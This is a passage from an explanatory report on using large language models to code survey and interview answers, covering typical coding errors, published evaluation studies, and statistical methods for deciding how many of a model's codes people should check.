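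It is also unclear how many of the unmatched codes were bad. Lin and colleagues regard all of them as valid because the model drew them from the interviews. As they say, an unmatched code may be a reasonable reading that people missed, but a code drawn from a text can still misdescribe it. According to second-hand figures from Jennings and colleagues (2025), 31% of the codes that an older model, GPT-4, generated from medical education transcripts matched human codes, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable. By those figures, about three in five unmatched codes were errors. The proportion may be quite different for GPT-5, and people would have to check its unmatched codes against the source passages to find out.

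Automatic measures can at least help a team decide where to start reading. *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) offers measures that can flag sets with too many codes or with irrelevant ones.

A theme can also be true to the texts but useless because it doesn't address the research question. *TopicGPT* (2023) introduced a system that prompts an LLM for topics, and compared its output with categories that experts had drawn up from the same survey answers. The system's topics covered many of the experts' categories, but some described background or non-answers rather than replies to the survey question. In the housing survey, "living with damp" might be an accurate theme in a study of how agents treat applicants, but a reviewer needs the research question at hand to see that it doesn't belong among the findings.

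### Altered quotations and overbroad summaries

An LLM generates quotations word by word, so it can produce one that nobody said. More subtly, it can alter a real remark by dropping a hedge, tidying the grammar or joining two sentences from different parts of an interview. It is unclear how often this happens in qualitative analysis. A script can search the transcripts for the exact wording of each quotation and flag any it doesn't find for a person to check. That person needs the original wording of a translated quotation and, ideally, the recording of a spoken one.

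A successful search for a quotation proves only that the speaker used those words. Suppose the woman in the housing survey said, "They told me the flat had gone, and at first I believed them." If the report quotes only "They told me the flat had gone" under a heading about the shortage of flats, the quotation is accurate but misleading. A reviewer needs to see the surrounding passage to notice the problem.

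Even a full quoted sentence can give a reviewer too little context to check an interpretation. Ornelas and colleagues picked excerpts related to learning by watching others from interviews with software engineers, then used GPT-4 to code them and justify each code. One engineer said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4's justification was that learning occurs when someone perceives a lack of authenticity in a leader. The quoted sentence doesn't mention learning. The rest of the interview may well support GPT-4's reading, since the researchers chose the excerpt for its relation to learning, but a reviewer would need the transcript to find out. The 25 experienced software engineering researchers who discussed the method at a workshop also raised loss of context as a risk, though the workshop collected their opinions and did not measure errors.

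Summaries also go wrong when they widen a claim. "Tenants are turned away because of their accents" might rest on 40 answers out of 10,000. The sentence omits the number, generalizes from survey respondents to tenants as a whole, and presents the respondents' explanation as an established cause. Each of the 40 answers supports it to some extent, so reading them one by one doesn't expose the problem. The reviewer needs the count, the answers behind the sentence and a description of who took part.

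People write overbroad summaries too. KBIA told its audience that the Missouri team's results were consistent with those of human researchers. That is a fair reading of 11 themes out of 12, but it leaves out that the system had merged and split themes.

Running an AI analysis again may miss errors that recur each time. In an evaluation of a quality improvement programme, researchers at the University of Colorado used AI to find themes in interviews and got four that were replicable and grounded in the data. CU Anschutz's *AI assisted thematic analysis in a quality improvement evaluation* quotes their article as saying that two other themes, which the AI also found consistently, came from subtle misrepresentations. A check for consistency alone would have kept all six themes, but the researchers noticed the misrepresentations because they knew the interviews thoroughly and audited the output.

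### A frame from somewhere else

Every analyst reads a text within some frame. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer who says that people in his team start pointing fingers whenever someone finds a bug. A coder who stays close to his words might write "Finger-Pointing When Bugs Are Found". One with a theory in mind might write "Absence of Psychological Safety", and one who wants to help managers might write "Need for Blame-Free Post-Mortem Process", a recommendation the engineer never made. All three can be useful if readers know which frame the coder chose. A problem arises when a model applies a frame that nobody asked for and that doesn't suit the respondents.

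The essay *When AI is Fluent in Data but Illiterate in Context* describes such a case. Its author surveyed 191 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo about technologies such as AI and blockchain. One question was whether they were confident that these technologies would benefit individuals, businesses and Congolese society, and another was about negative effects. The author gave the answers to ChatGPT (version unspecified) with an open prompt to identify and organise themes. For these two questions, ChatGPT returned "Misinformation Resistance" as the dominant theme.

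In the author's reading, the main worry was job loss, both among respondents who were confident about the technology and among those who were not. Respondents also doubted that the benefits would reach beyond a few cities, feared becoming dependent on machines, and distrusted the institutions that would have to regulate them. The author traces that distrust to colonial rule, conflict and foreign exploitation, and considers it a reasonable political judgement. ChatGPT's label presented the distrust as a problem with how people handle information. An agency that believed the label might pay for a campaign to correct false beliefs, when respondents were asking for regulation and worrying about work.

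The essay is the researcher's own account. It doesn't include the full set of answers or a second person's coding, or say whether ChatGPT gave the same theme when asked again. The author suspects that the training data came mostly from countries where people take the legitimacy of institutions for granted, so the model treats scepticism as a deviation to be explained. That is plausible, but one case can't establish it. The prompt also gave ChatGPT no guidance on interpretation, and adding a few sentences about Congolese history might have produced a different label.

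The essay's claim that only someone who knew the context could see the error seems too strong for this example. Only one of the 191 respondents gave an answer that could have produced the label, and that answer was the single word "Misinformation". Anyone who could read the answers would have found this by checking which ones supported the theme, and a simple count would have shown how many people mentioned jobs.

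The error would have been harder to notice if the label had been more plausible. If ChatGPT had called the theme "lack of confidence in new technology" and placed the distrustful answers under it, every passage would have seemed to fit. A reviewer would have needed to know what Congolese people have experienced from their governments and from foreign companies, and to recognise that the respondents were talking about power. A second reader with that knowledge would also help check the author's interpretation. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people from different institutions produced substantively different codebooks from the same data.

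## Is human review necessary? The argument, the objections and the replies

The errors described so far don't by themselves prove that people have to look for them. A better model may make fewer, a second model may find many of the rest, and human coders make errors of their own. The usual argument for human review rests on four premises:

1. AI systems make errors that their output does not reveal.
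2. Success on one task does not guarantee success on the next.
3. People catch some errors that the systems miss.
4. Someone must answer for the findings.

If hidden errors are common and test results don't carry over to new data, a team has to check its coding on its own data. If people catch errors that systems miss, people should do at least some of the checking. Whoever is responsible for the findings also needs good reason to believe them.

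For the housing survey, "human review is necessary" can mean that people must check the code the model assigned to each of the 10,000 answers, that they must check a sample of a few hundred, or only that a named researcher must take responsibility for the published figure. A good argument for one of these claims may not support the others well.

### The professional case for involving people

In May 2026, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) recommended involving people in every survey research activity that uses generative AI. Rothschild and colleagues, who wrote the task force's report, point out that models produce fluent but false statements, misread instructions, and don't reliably keep to limits unless researchers specify, test and monitor those limits. An AI interviewer, for example, may ask the researchers' question and then improvise an inappropriate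 or irrelevant follow-up. The task force suggests running a few interviews and reading the transcripts before the full launch.

It also warns against relying on earlier results. An LLM that translates a questionnaire well into Spanish and Chinese may do much worse in another language, so each new use needs its own test data. Results can go out of date even for the same use, because the provider may update the model or different people may start answering the survey. If the housing team tests its model in January and codes the June answers with an updated version, it has tested a different system from the one it uses.

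Rothschild and colleagues caution against leaving the evaluation to another LLM, an approach they call "LLMs all the way down". They cite research in which LLM judges often agreed with human raters, and other research in which LLMs preferred text written by LLMs. They accept LLM evaluators for well-defined tasks with a clear right answer, such as applying a fixed rubric, provided people supervise them and compare their judgments with human ones.

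These are professional recommendations based on other people's studies. The task force did not test how much review a project needs, and it lists the minimum oversight needed to keep errors within acceptable bounds as an open research question. Its report is therefore more useful for deciding whether people should be involved than for deciding how much they should read.

Crockett (2026), a Princeton psychologist whose own lab uses machine learning to analyse social media, worries about more than wrong codes. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, an essay in *Daedalus*, Crockett thinks that researchers risk giving up their epistemic agency, meaning their control over what they ask and how they gain knowledge. Under what Crockett calls an illusion of objectivity, they treat a model as a neutral reader, although it reflects the views of its engineers and of the people represented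 in its training data. Under an illusion of exploratory breadth, they mistake the questions that automated tools can handle for all possible questions about social life. Crockett adds that funding from technology companies adds to these risks, and that a field may narrow its methods and questions as a result.

Checking codes does not widen the range of questions a team studies. An LLM can help the housing team count how many of 10,000 people wrote about discrimination, but somebody may have to spend weeks in a letting office to learn how agents decide whom to call back. If the team drops that fieldwork because coding with an LLM is easier, a reviewer who confirms every code won't notice that the question about agents has gone unstudied.

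Crockett offers an argument but no new data, so it is hard to say how many researchers are under either illusion. The proposed remedies include open models with documented training, tools built for particular scientific tasks, and continued investment in ethnographic work. An open model lets a team keep the same version throughout a project, but its labels can still be biased in one direction, as they were in Kotte's audit.

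### Do the premises hold?

The premise that errors are hidden holds for misreadings but not for every failure. A wrong code usually looks just like a right one. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, had GPT-5.2 code the same 1,419 survey answers three times, and any two runs agreed on 92% to 94% of the answers. If each answer has one correct coding, at least one run was wrong wherever two runs disagreed, but someone who saw only one run couldn't tell which answers those were. Missing rows are easier to spot. When the researchers sent a model 50 answers in one request, they sometimes got only 47 coded rows back, which a script can detect by counting the rows.

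In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested whether success on one task carries over to another. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 yes/no coding tasks from 11 social science articles. The data were in password-protected archives or came from the researchers who had collected them, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised the human labels in training. For each task, Pangakis and Wolken tried the original codebook on 250 texts, revised the prompt after looking at the errors, and then tested the revised prompt on 1,000 other texts.

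They report the results partly as F1, which has this formula:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The invented housing model, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, has an F1 of 0.67. Across the 27 tasks, GPT-4's median F1 was 0.71 and its median accuracy was 85%. On eight tasks, precision and recall were both above 0.7. On nine, GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases, made more false flags than correct ones, or did both. Two tasks used the same collection of political speeches, but GPT-4 scored 0.81 on one and 0.26 on the other, so testing only the easier task would not have revealed the low score on the harder one.

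Some of the low scores may be due to errors in the published human labels, which Pangakis and Wolken treat as correct, or to the rarity of some categories. They published the final version of the study in 2025, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better on many of the tasks. But newer models still perform unevenly. In the KoboToolbox benchmark of April 2026, several models with high overall agreement were weak at recognising discrimination.

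It is harder to test whether people catch a system's errors, because someone has to know where the errors are. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a test possible. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool, not an LLM, showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The fault fed the tool wrong values, often zeros, so some scores were too low and others too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

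Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the rest. They had evidently noticed risks that the score understated, and the investigations tended to confirm those risks. Social workers accepted more than half of the investigated families with understated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

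Staff corrected overstated scores less reliably. The tool marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. They investigated 66% of the reports with this mark, including 57% of those marked by mistake. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparably clear correction of overstated risk.

The hotline staff also had advantages that a reviewer of coded answers may lack. They had information from the call, they could look up the county's records, which still held the correct values, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer who reads *asiento* in a housing transcript has only the text that misled the model. With the recording, her position would be much more like that of the hotline staff. The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't establish which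 of these advantages mattered. It supports the premise that people catch some errors, but gives no reason to expect them to catch most.

### When the model codes better than its reviewers

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the people available for checking are worse coders than the model. Hudde and Taflinger have strong evidence for this. They used 1,419 answers from Americans aged 20 to 33, who explained in about 15 words on average why they would or wouldn't date someone from the other political party. The codebook had 15 codes, including separate ones for refusing because they expected arguments and refusing because they thought badly of the other side. Two master's students and eight models applied the codebook, and Hudde and Taflinger then compared the results with their own coding of the answers.

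The students reached kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' codes, and 0.60 against each other. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72, and coding the whole set with it cost about $1.70. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also beat both students. None of these three models did substantially worse than both students on any code. Nearly all the models improved when the prompt included 200 answers the researchers had coded.

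The differences between coders would hardly have changed the researchers' conclusions. The same respondents had also rated fictional dating profiles. Those whose answers showed they were unwilling to date across party lines reacted strongly against profiles from the other party, while those who were willing barely reacted. This result was almost identical whether the researchers, the students or the models did the coding.

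Suppose the students had reviewed Claude's codes and replaced every one they disagreed with. If seeing Claude's codes had not swayed them, the result would have been their own coding, with a kappa of 0.65 or 0.66 instead of 0.72. The review would have added work and made the data worse.

This is a good reason not to let less accurate coders overrule a model case by case, but a poor reason to do without human coding, because the comparison depends on it. Hudde and Taflinger had coded all 1,419 answers themselves and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Without those codes, they wouldn't have known that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the students, or that GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4 did worse. They had also written the codebook, so their reading of a borderline answer counted as correct even if it was unusual. On 17% of the answers, neither student matched them, and other experts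 might have sided with the students on some of those.

The study covers one question in one language, and Hudde and Taflinger recommend that other teams make two checks before relying on its result. The first is to code a random sample of perhaps 200 answers by hand and calculate kappa against the model's codes. The second is to read some of the model's output in random order to look for systematic problems.

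### When people and AI do worse together

A broader objection comes from research on people and AI systems working together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare results on different scales, the review used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

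$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{better alone}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is average performance, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, and $J$ is a factor just below 1 that corrects for small samples. A negative $g$ means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Results included | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
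| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better alone than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Combinations of people and AI still did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But most people who set up such a system hope it will do better than either one alone, since otherwise they could just use the better of the two.

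One experiment in the review shows why it matters whether people or the AI are better alone. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

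This makes the objection stronger for text coding, because choosing codes from a codebook is a decision task. If the model is also better than its reviewers, as Claude was better than the students, the work has two features that were associated with losses in the review.

However, in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A reviewer works this way when she goes through the housing model's codes and changes the ones she thinks are wrong. But a researcher who codes 300 answers blind and compares her codes with the model's to estimate recall can't make the model's codes worse, because she doesn't change them. Her comparison also shows whether people or the model are better at the task, which the team needs to know before it can apply the finding.

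Results also varied widely around the average, and a loss in one set-up doesn't rule out a gain in another. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but three experiments are far too few to rely on.

Later work has found the same general pattern with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, preprint, October 2026) covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

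In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. For the housing survey, the model might code the clear answers and people might code the unclear ones. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways too.

The new review itself used a hybrid pipeline. AI agents searched for, screened and read the papers, then extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three steps, and an agent built on a different family of models checked more. The researchers call their own checks a sanity check and warn that agreement between agents doesn't establish accuracy. Even if all 30 papers at a step had no errors, the true error rate could still have been almost 10%. The similarity to the 2024 result makes the new figures more credible,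 but a larger independent check would help.

### When a second model does the checking

If people are slow and sometimes worse than the model, a second model could review the first one's work. Dunivin and colleagues tried this in January 2026 with the Apache emails. After GPT-4o assigned the codes, a separate request to GPT-4o acted as a critic for the four codes with the most false flags. For each email given one of these codes, the critic received the text, the code's definition and the first model's reason for assigning it, and then confirmed or withdrew the code.

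F1 rose for all four codes, by between 0.04 and 0.25. The gain was largest for "mentor engagement", from 0.55 to 0.79, which may well make an unusable code usable. The critic also cost little to run because it reviewed only the emails with a code, about 15% of the total. A team could also use a stronger model as the critic, or several different models.

But the critic let through between 16% and 42% of the false flags, depending on the code, and withdrew some correct codes. It also could not find missed cases, because it reviewed only the emails that the first model had coded.

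For the code "cultural alignment", 27% of GPT-4o's flags were false, close to the 25% in the invented housing survey. The critic withdrew 75% of GPT-4o's false flags, and 80% of the flags it withdrew were false. At the same rates, a critic in the housing survey would withdraw 94 of the 400 flags, 75 of them false and 19 correct.

| | Before the critic | After the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 400 | 306 |
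| Correct flags | 300 | 281 |
| Precision | 75% | 92% |
| Recall | 60% | 56% |
| Reported share of discrimination (true share: 5%) | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Each remaining flag is now more likely to be correct, but the survey's main figure is less accurate. The critic removed most of the false flags that had been offsetting missed cases, but found none of the missed cases. Dunivin and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest making the first model more inclusive, and sampling the uncoded texts to see whether those need a critic too.

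The critic also depended on human work. One researcher had read 360 coded emails and identified the typical errors, and the critic's instructions were to look for exactly those errors. The same emails contributed to the final scores, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new material. Using a critic from another company's model family doesn't guarantee an independent check, since different models can make similar mistakes, as Vaccaro and colleagues note about their own audit agent.

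The close reading also revealed problems in the human labels. Emails that only debated a rule were rare in the first test set, and neither the codebook nor the reference labels had dealt with them clearly. The researchers tightened the rules and corrected some of the reference labels. They add that a disagreement with the model sometimes exposes something a human missed. The model's output was valuable here because it showed the researchers where to look again, but they could decide what the code should mean only by referring to the purpose of their study.

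### How much people have to check

This evidence does not support a general rule that people must check every output. Checking every output for the housing survey would take a little over 80 hours, nearly as long as coding the answers by hand. If the reviewers were less accurate than the model, their corrections could make the data worse.

There are good reasons to check every item in a smaller set, though. Rothschild and colleagues consider more comprehensive review appropriate for high-risk work, such as research with sensitive populations or tasks where researchers would have little chance to correct mistakes. Quotations chosen for publication are one such set, because a remark that identifies someone is hard to retract once published.

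Pangakis and Wolken propose having people read every text that the model flags. GPT-4's recall exceeded its precision on 20 of their 27 tasks, so it tended to find the true cases along with many false ones, which people could then remove. In the housing survey, reading the 400 flagged answers would take less than three and a half hours. But the invented model's recall is lower than its precision, and reading only the flagged answers wouldn't find any of the 200 cases it missed. The team would need to know the model's recall before choosing this kind of review, and it can't estimate recall without reading some of the unflagged answers.

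The claim that people must check a sample has the best support. The researchers compared GPT-4's codes with human ones and found that its results differed widely between tasks on the same texts. Hudde and Taflinger, who report some of the best results for LLMs, still recommend coding a sample by hand. But this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies tested whether projects that checked a sample had more accurate findings than projects that checked nothing.

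None of the coding experiments in this section used a model released since summer 2026. Pangakis and Wolken tested GPT-4, Dunivin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and Hudde and Taflinger tested the models available in early 2026. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes on the housing answers. The team could then correct less, but it would still need some human codes from its own survey to check whether the model had improved on these answers.

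Experiments can't settle whether people must remain responsible, because that is a question about how research ought to work. Rothschild and colleagues hold that responsibility never passes from the researchers to the system. One could object that a researcher can be responsible for an analysis without checking any of it, just as she answers for the results of her statistics software without checking its arithmetic. But other people have tested that software, and it calculates an average the same way for every dataset. Testing an LLM on answers about dating gives no such assurance about how it will handle answers about housing. A researcher can accept the blame for errors in a housing report, but unless she has seen the model's codes compared with human ones, she can't give anyone a good reason to believe the report's figures.

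## Testing the system and choosing what people read

The housing team needs people to code a sample of its own survey answers before it can judge the model's codes. They should do this before the model codes all 10,000 answers, while a fault in the codebook or the prompt is still easy to fix. After the full run, the team has to choose which of the model's codes people will read. The test sample should represent the whole survey, but a review that aims to correct mistakes should concentrate on answers where mistakes are likely.

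### Making the reference labels

The team can start by drawing two random samples of 300 answers each, a development set and a final test set. It uses the development set to improve the codebook and the prompt, and sets the test set aside so that nobody can adjust the prompt to suit those answers.

An opinion article in the Hindustan Times points out that unseen test cases may still be unrepresentative. If the team set aside the first 300 answers to arrive, it could keep them out of the prompt, but they might come mostly from younger tenants who reply on their phones within minutes. Random selection avoids this. The team may also want to try the model on hard cases, such as answers that describe unequal treatment without naming it. It should collect and report on these separately, because results from a mixture of routine and hard cases don't show how the model will do on the survey as a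 whole.

Two people then code every answer in both sets blind. Marston and colleagues had a good way of settling disagreements in the KoboToolbox benchmark, where the lead researcher read the transcript and both coders' reasons before deciding on a code. The coders had also rated how relevant each of the other categories was to the transcript, which later let the researchers distinguish a model that had picked the speaker's second most important need from one that had picked a need nobody mentioned. In the housing survey, the coders could simply mark each answer as clear or borderline.

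The adjudicator should also record why the coders disagreed. If one of them overlooked a sentence, the adjudicator corrects the label. If the codebook doesn't say whether refusing tenants on benefits counts as discrimination, the team has to write a rule and recheck the answers it has already coded. Some answers, such as "They changed their minds when I turned up", don't contain enough information to tell whether they describe discrimination, and a third person's vote can't settle it. The team should label such answers "unclear" and report how many there are.

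Once the results on the development set are good enough, the team runs the model on the final test set. If the team then changes the prompt because of what it sees there, it needs new test answers, since the old ones have become development material.

A random sample of 300 answers should contain about 15 reports of discrimination. Suppose the model finds nine of them and wrongly flags three other answers, giving a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%. These match the true figures for the whole survey, but the team can't know that from so few cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 80% for recall and from 47% to 91% for precision. The team should report both measures with their intervals for every category, because an average over all categories can hide a poor result on a rare one.

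To find out how many true cases a narrower interval requires, the team can use this approximation, where $p$ is the expected recall and $d$ is the margin of error it will accept:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With a recall of 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, $n$ is about 92. Only one answer in 20 reports discrimination, so the team would have to code about 1,840 random answers to get 92 true cases, which would take each coder roughly 15 hours. The 200 answers that Hudde and Taflinger suggest coding by hand may be plenty for a common code, but they would contain only about ten reports of discrimination, too few to measure recall for a code this rare.

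### What to test besides accuracy

Testing a system takes more than measuring recall and precision on one test set. Rothschild and colleagues group the necessary tests under four criteria: validity, performance, sensitivity and reliability.

Validity concerns whether the model does the intended task or an easier one that resembles it. A model that looks for words like "racist" and "foreigner" would do well on test answers that name discrimination but miss many that only describe it. The housing team can check for this by comparing recall on the two kinds of answer. Rothschild and colleagues also recommend looking for codes whose meaning drifts and for catch-all codes that the model uses too often. They suggest that the prompt tell the model not to infer more than the text supports and allow it to flag answers for human review.

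Performance is how well the model does the task, judged by measures and thresholds that the researchers set before using it in production. Suppose the housing team decides that recall has to be at least 75%. Nine out of 15 falls short of that, but a model with a true recall of 75% would find nine or fewer of 15 about 15% of the time. The team should therefore decide in advance how many test cases it needs as well as what score it wants. Rothschild and colleagues advise against using a model's output in substantive analysis until the model has passed tests of both validity and performance. Where feasible, they also want separate results for subgroups and rare categories. In the housing survey, people who answered in Spanish would be one such subgroup.

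To test sensitivity, researchers make small, reasonable changes and see whether the results change. They can reword the prompt, swap the model, or let the model defer uncertain answers instead of forcing it to choose. In Kotte's audit of small models, rewording the prompt moved one estimate of the share opposed to abortion by almost 17 points. If the housing team's figure for discrimination jumps from 4% to 7% when the team rewords the prompt, it can't publish either number with much confidence. The jump may also mean that the codebook leaves too much open to interpretation.

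Reliability means getting consistent results when the same process is repeated under the same conditions. A team that codes new answers every week can rerun a fixed set of old ones from time to time. If the codes for the old answers change, a trend in the new ones may have come from the model rather than from a change in tenants' experiences.

However, a model can make the same mistake in every run. In the KoboToolbox benchmark, the models with an alpha of at least 0.80 gave each transcript the same code in all seven runs, while Mistral Large 3 gave a third of the transcripts two or three different codes. Yet six of the 14 models that the researchers examined closely were weak at recognising discrimination, which comparing runs alone would not have revealed.

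### Separating model errors from ambiguous answers

When the model disagrees with the reference labels, the team needs to know whether a better model or prompt would help. If an answer is ambiguous, refining the prompt further may only fit the model to the habits of the two people who made the labels.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. After the team has settled the reference labels, it gives a small sample to two new people who know the subject. They code it with the same instructions as the model and as much time as they need, so that fatigue and haste cause few of their errors. The method assumes that their remaining errors come largely from the task itself.

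It is designed for ordered categories, such as the scale from 0 to 2 for how specific a student's study goal is. Xu and colleagues treat an error of one step as a dispute over a boundary and an error of two or more steps as a misunderstanding of the concept. For each type, they estimate the part of the model's error rate that comes from the task:

$$e_{\text{task}} = \frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

Here $m$ is the share of texts on which the model makes that type of error, and $h$ is the share on which the new coders do. The rest of $m$ counts as the model's own error. If the model is one step off on 20% of texts and the new coders on 10%, the formula attributes about 7 percentage points to the task and 13 to the model.

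The split is fairly arbitrary. If the new coders and the model both err on 20% of texts, the formula still attributes half of the model's errors to the model itself, although it did no worse than people who know the subject. The formula also compares only overall rates, so the result is the same whether the new coders got the same texts wrong as the model or different ones. The method is a useful reminder that near-perfect agreement may be impossible, but its estimates are too rough to treat as measurements.

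A yes/no code has no neighbouring categories, so the housing team would do better to look at individual answers. Suppose the model and the reference labels differ on 40 development answers. The team mixes these with 40 on which they agree and gives all 80 to two new coders, who don't know which are which. If both new coders agree with the reference label, the model probably made a mistake, and a clearer prompt or another model may help. If they disagree with each other, the codebook or the answer is probably ambiguous. If both agree with the model, the reference label may be wrong. The team includes the 40 undisputed answers because the model and the original coders can make the same mistake. If it rechecked only disputed labels, its corrections could raise the model's score but would rarely lower it.

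### Choosing the answers to review

After the full run, the housing team has 400 flagged answers, 9,600 unflagged ones and limited time to review them. The table compares the main ways to choose a review sample. It assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read, which is optimistic.

| What people read | What they find | What they don't find |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 flagged answers | All 100 false flags | All 200 missed cases |
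| A random 300 of all answers | About 3 false flags and 6 missed cases, enough for a rough estimate of both | Nearly all of the individual errors |
| A random 300 of the unflagged answers | About 6 missed cases | All false flags, and most missed cases |
| A fixed number from each category | Wrong assignments in every category, including rare ones | Most missed cases, unless the sample of uncoded answers is large |
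| Answers on which the model is unsure | Borderline and unclear answers | Errors the model makes with high confidence |
| Answers on which several models disagree | Errors that only some of the models make | Errors that all the models share |

Reading the flagged answers raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 60%. The reported share of discrimination falls to 3%, for the same reason as with the critic model.

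Reading the flagged answers also does little to narrow the estimate of recall. If the team reads all 400 flagged answers plus 300 unflagged ones, and finds six missed cases among the unflagged, it can estimate recall only as between 42% and 77%. If it had read 700 answers drawn at random from the whole survey, and the system had flagged 21 of the 35 true cases among them, the interval would have been similar, at 44% to 74%. Most of the uncertainty is about how many cases the system missed, and only reading more unflagged answers reduces it.

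If the reviewers find no missed case at all among 300 unflagged answers, the team still can't conclude that there are none. When a share $p$ of the unflagged answers are missed cases, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that remains plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 answers, $p$ is about 1%, so up to 96 of the 9,600 unflagged answers could still be missed cases. If the model had found 300 true cases, recall could be as low as 76%. To be reasonably sure that recall was above 90%, the team would have to read about 860 unflagged answers without finding a missed case. In the invented survey, which has 200 missed cases, the chance that a sample of 300 would contain none of them is about one in 500.

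Sampling from each category is most useful when the codebook is long. Suppose the housing survey has 20 codes and the model assigned one of them to only 50 answers. A random sample of 300 would contain one or two of those 50. Reading 30 answers from every category gives a first impression of each code's precision. It can also turn up some missed cases, such as an answer about discrimination that the model coded as "viewings cancelled at short notice". To calculate a figure for the whole survey from such a sample, the team has to weight each category by its size. Otherwise a code with 50 answers counts as much as one with 3,000.

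### When the model is unsure or models disagree

Reviewers could save a lot of time if the system showed them where it had probably gone wrong. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, tested a combination of two signals of likely error. They used 1,034 pairs of a search query and a question that a search engine might ask to clarify it, with a few answer options. Crowdworkers had already rated the pairs from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as overall quality and coverage of the topic. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Cohere Command R+ and Mistral 7B then rated them too, each giving its confidence in every rating as a percentage.

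The system took the models' majority rating and averaged their stated confidence. It accepted the rating without review if the average was high enough and the four confidence figures were close together. Otherwise it sent the item to a person. Tavakoli and Zamani used a tenth of the data to choose separate cut-offs for each aspect. For preference ratings, for example, the average had to be at least 90% and the standard deviation no more than 14 points.

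This reduced the number of labels for human review by 24% to 45%. The combined labels agreed well with the crowdworkers' ratings, with weighted kappas between 0.76 and 0.85, while no single model scored above 0.38. Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones.

The agreement looks better than it should because nobody reviewed anything during the experiment. Each item that the system sent for review received the crowdworkers' rating, and the evaluation then compared it with that same rating. On preference, this applied to 55% of the items, which therefore matched perfectly. The published results imply that between 51% and 71% of the ratings the system accepted differed from the crowdworkers', depending on the aspect. Most of these were only one point off, and people often disagree about whether to give a 4 or a 5. But on a yes/no code such as discrimination, any difference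 means the opposite answer.

The disagreement signal was also weaker than its name suggests, because it measured the spread of the models' confidence figures and not of their ratings. If three models rate an item 4, the fourth rates it 1, and all four report 95% confidence, the spread is zero and the system accepts the 4. A team that wants to find disagreements should compare the ratings themselves.

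The four models are old, and newer ones may give more accurate confidence estimates, but they can still all make the same mistake with high confidence. The woman who lost a viewing because of her accent never mentions discrimination. If three models all code her answer as a cancelled viewing with high confidence, nobody will read it. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that researchers also disagreed on, so checking where models disagree is probably better for finding ambiguous answers than for finding mistakes the models share.

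These signals are still useful for deciding what to read first. Suppose a second model picks out 600 of the 9,600 unflagged answers as doubtful, and these include 120 of the 200 missed cases. Reviewers who read those 600 answers find the 120 cases in five hours, compared with about 12 if they had read 600 at random. Recall rises from 60% to 84%. The other 80 missed cases are among the 9,000 answers that neither model picked out, and the team can estimate their number only by reading a random sample of those 9,000. Projects that use confidence or disagreement should therefore always set aside time to read a random sample of the answers that look fine. The team can also use this sample to correct its published estimates.

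### More review where errors matter more

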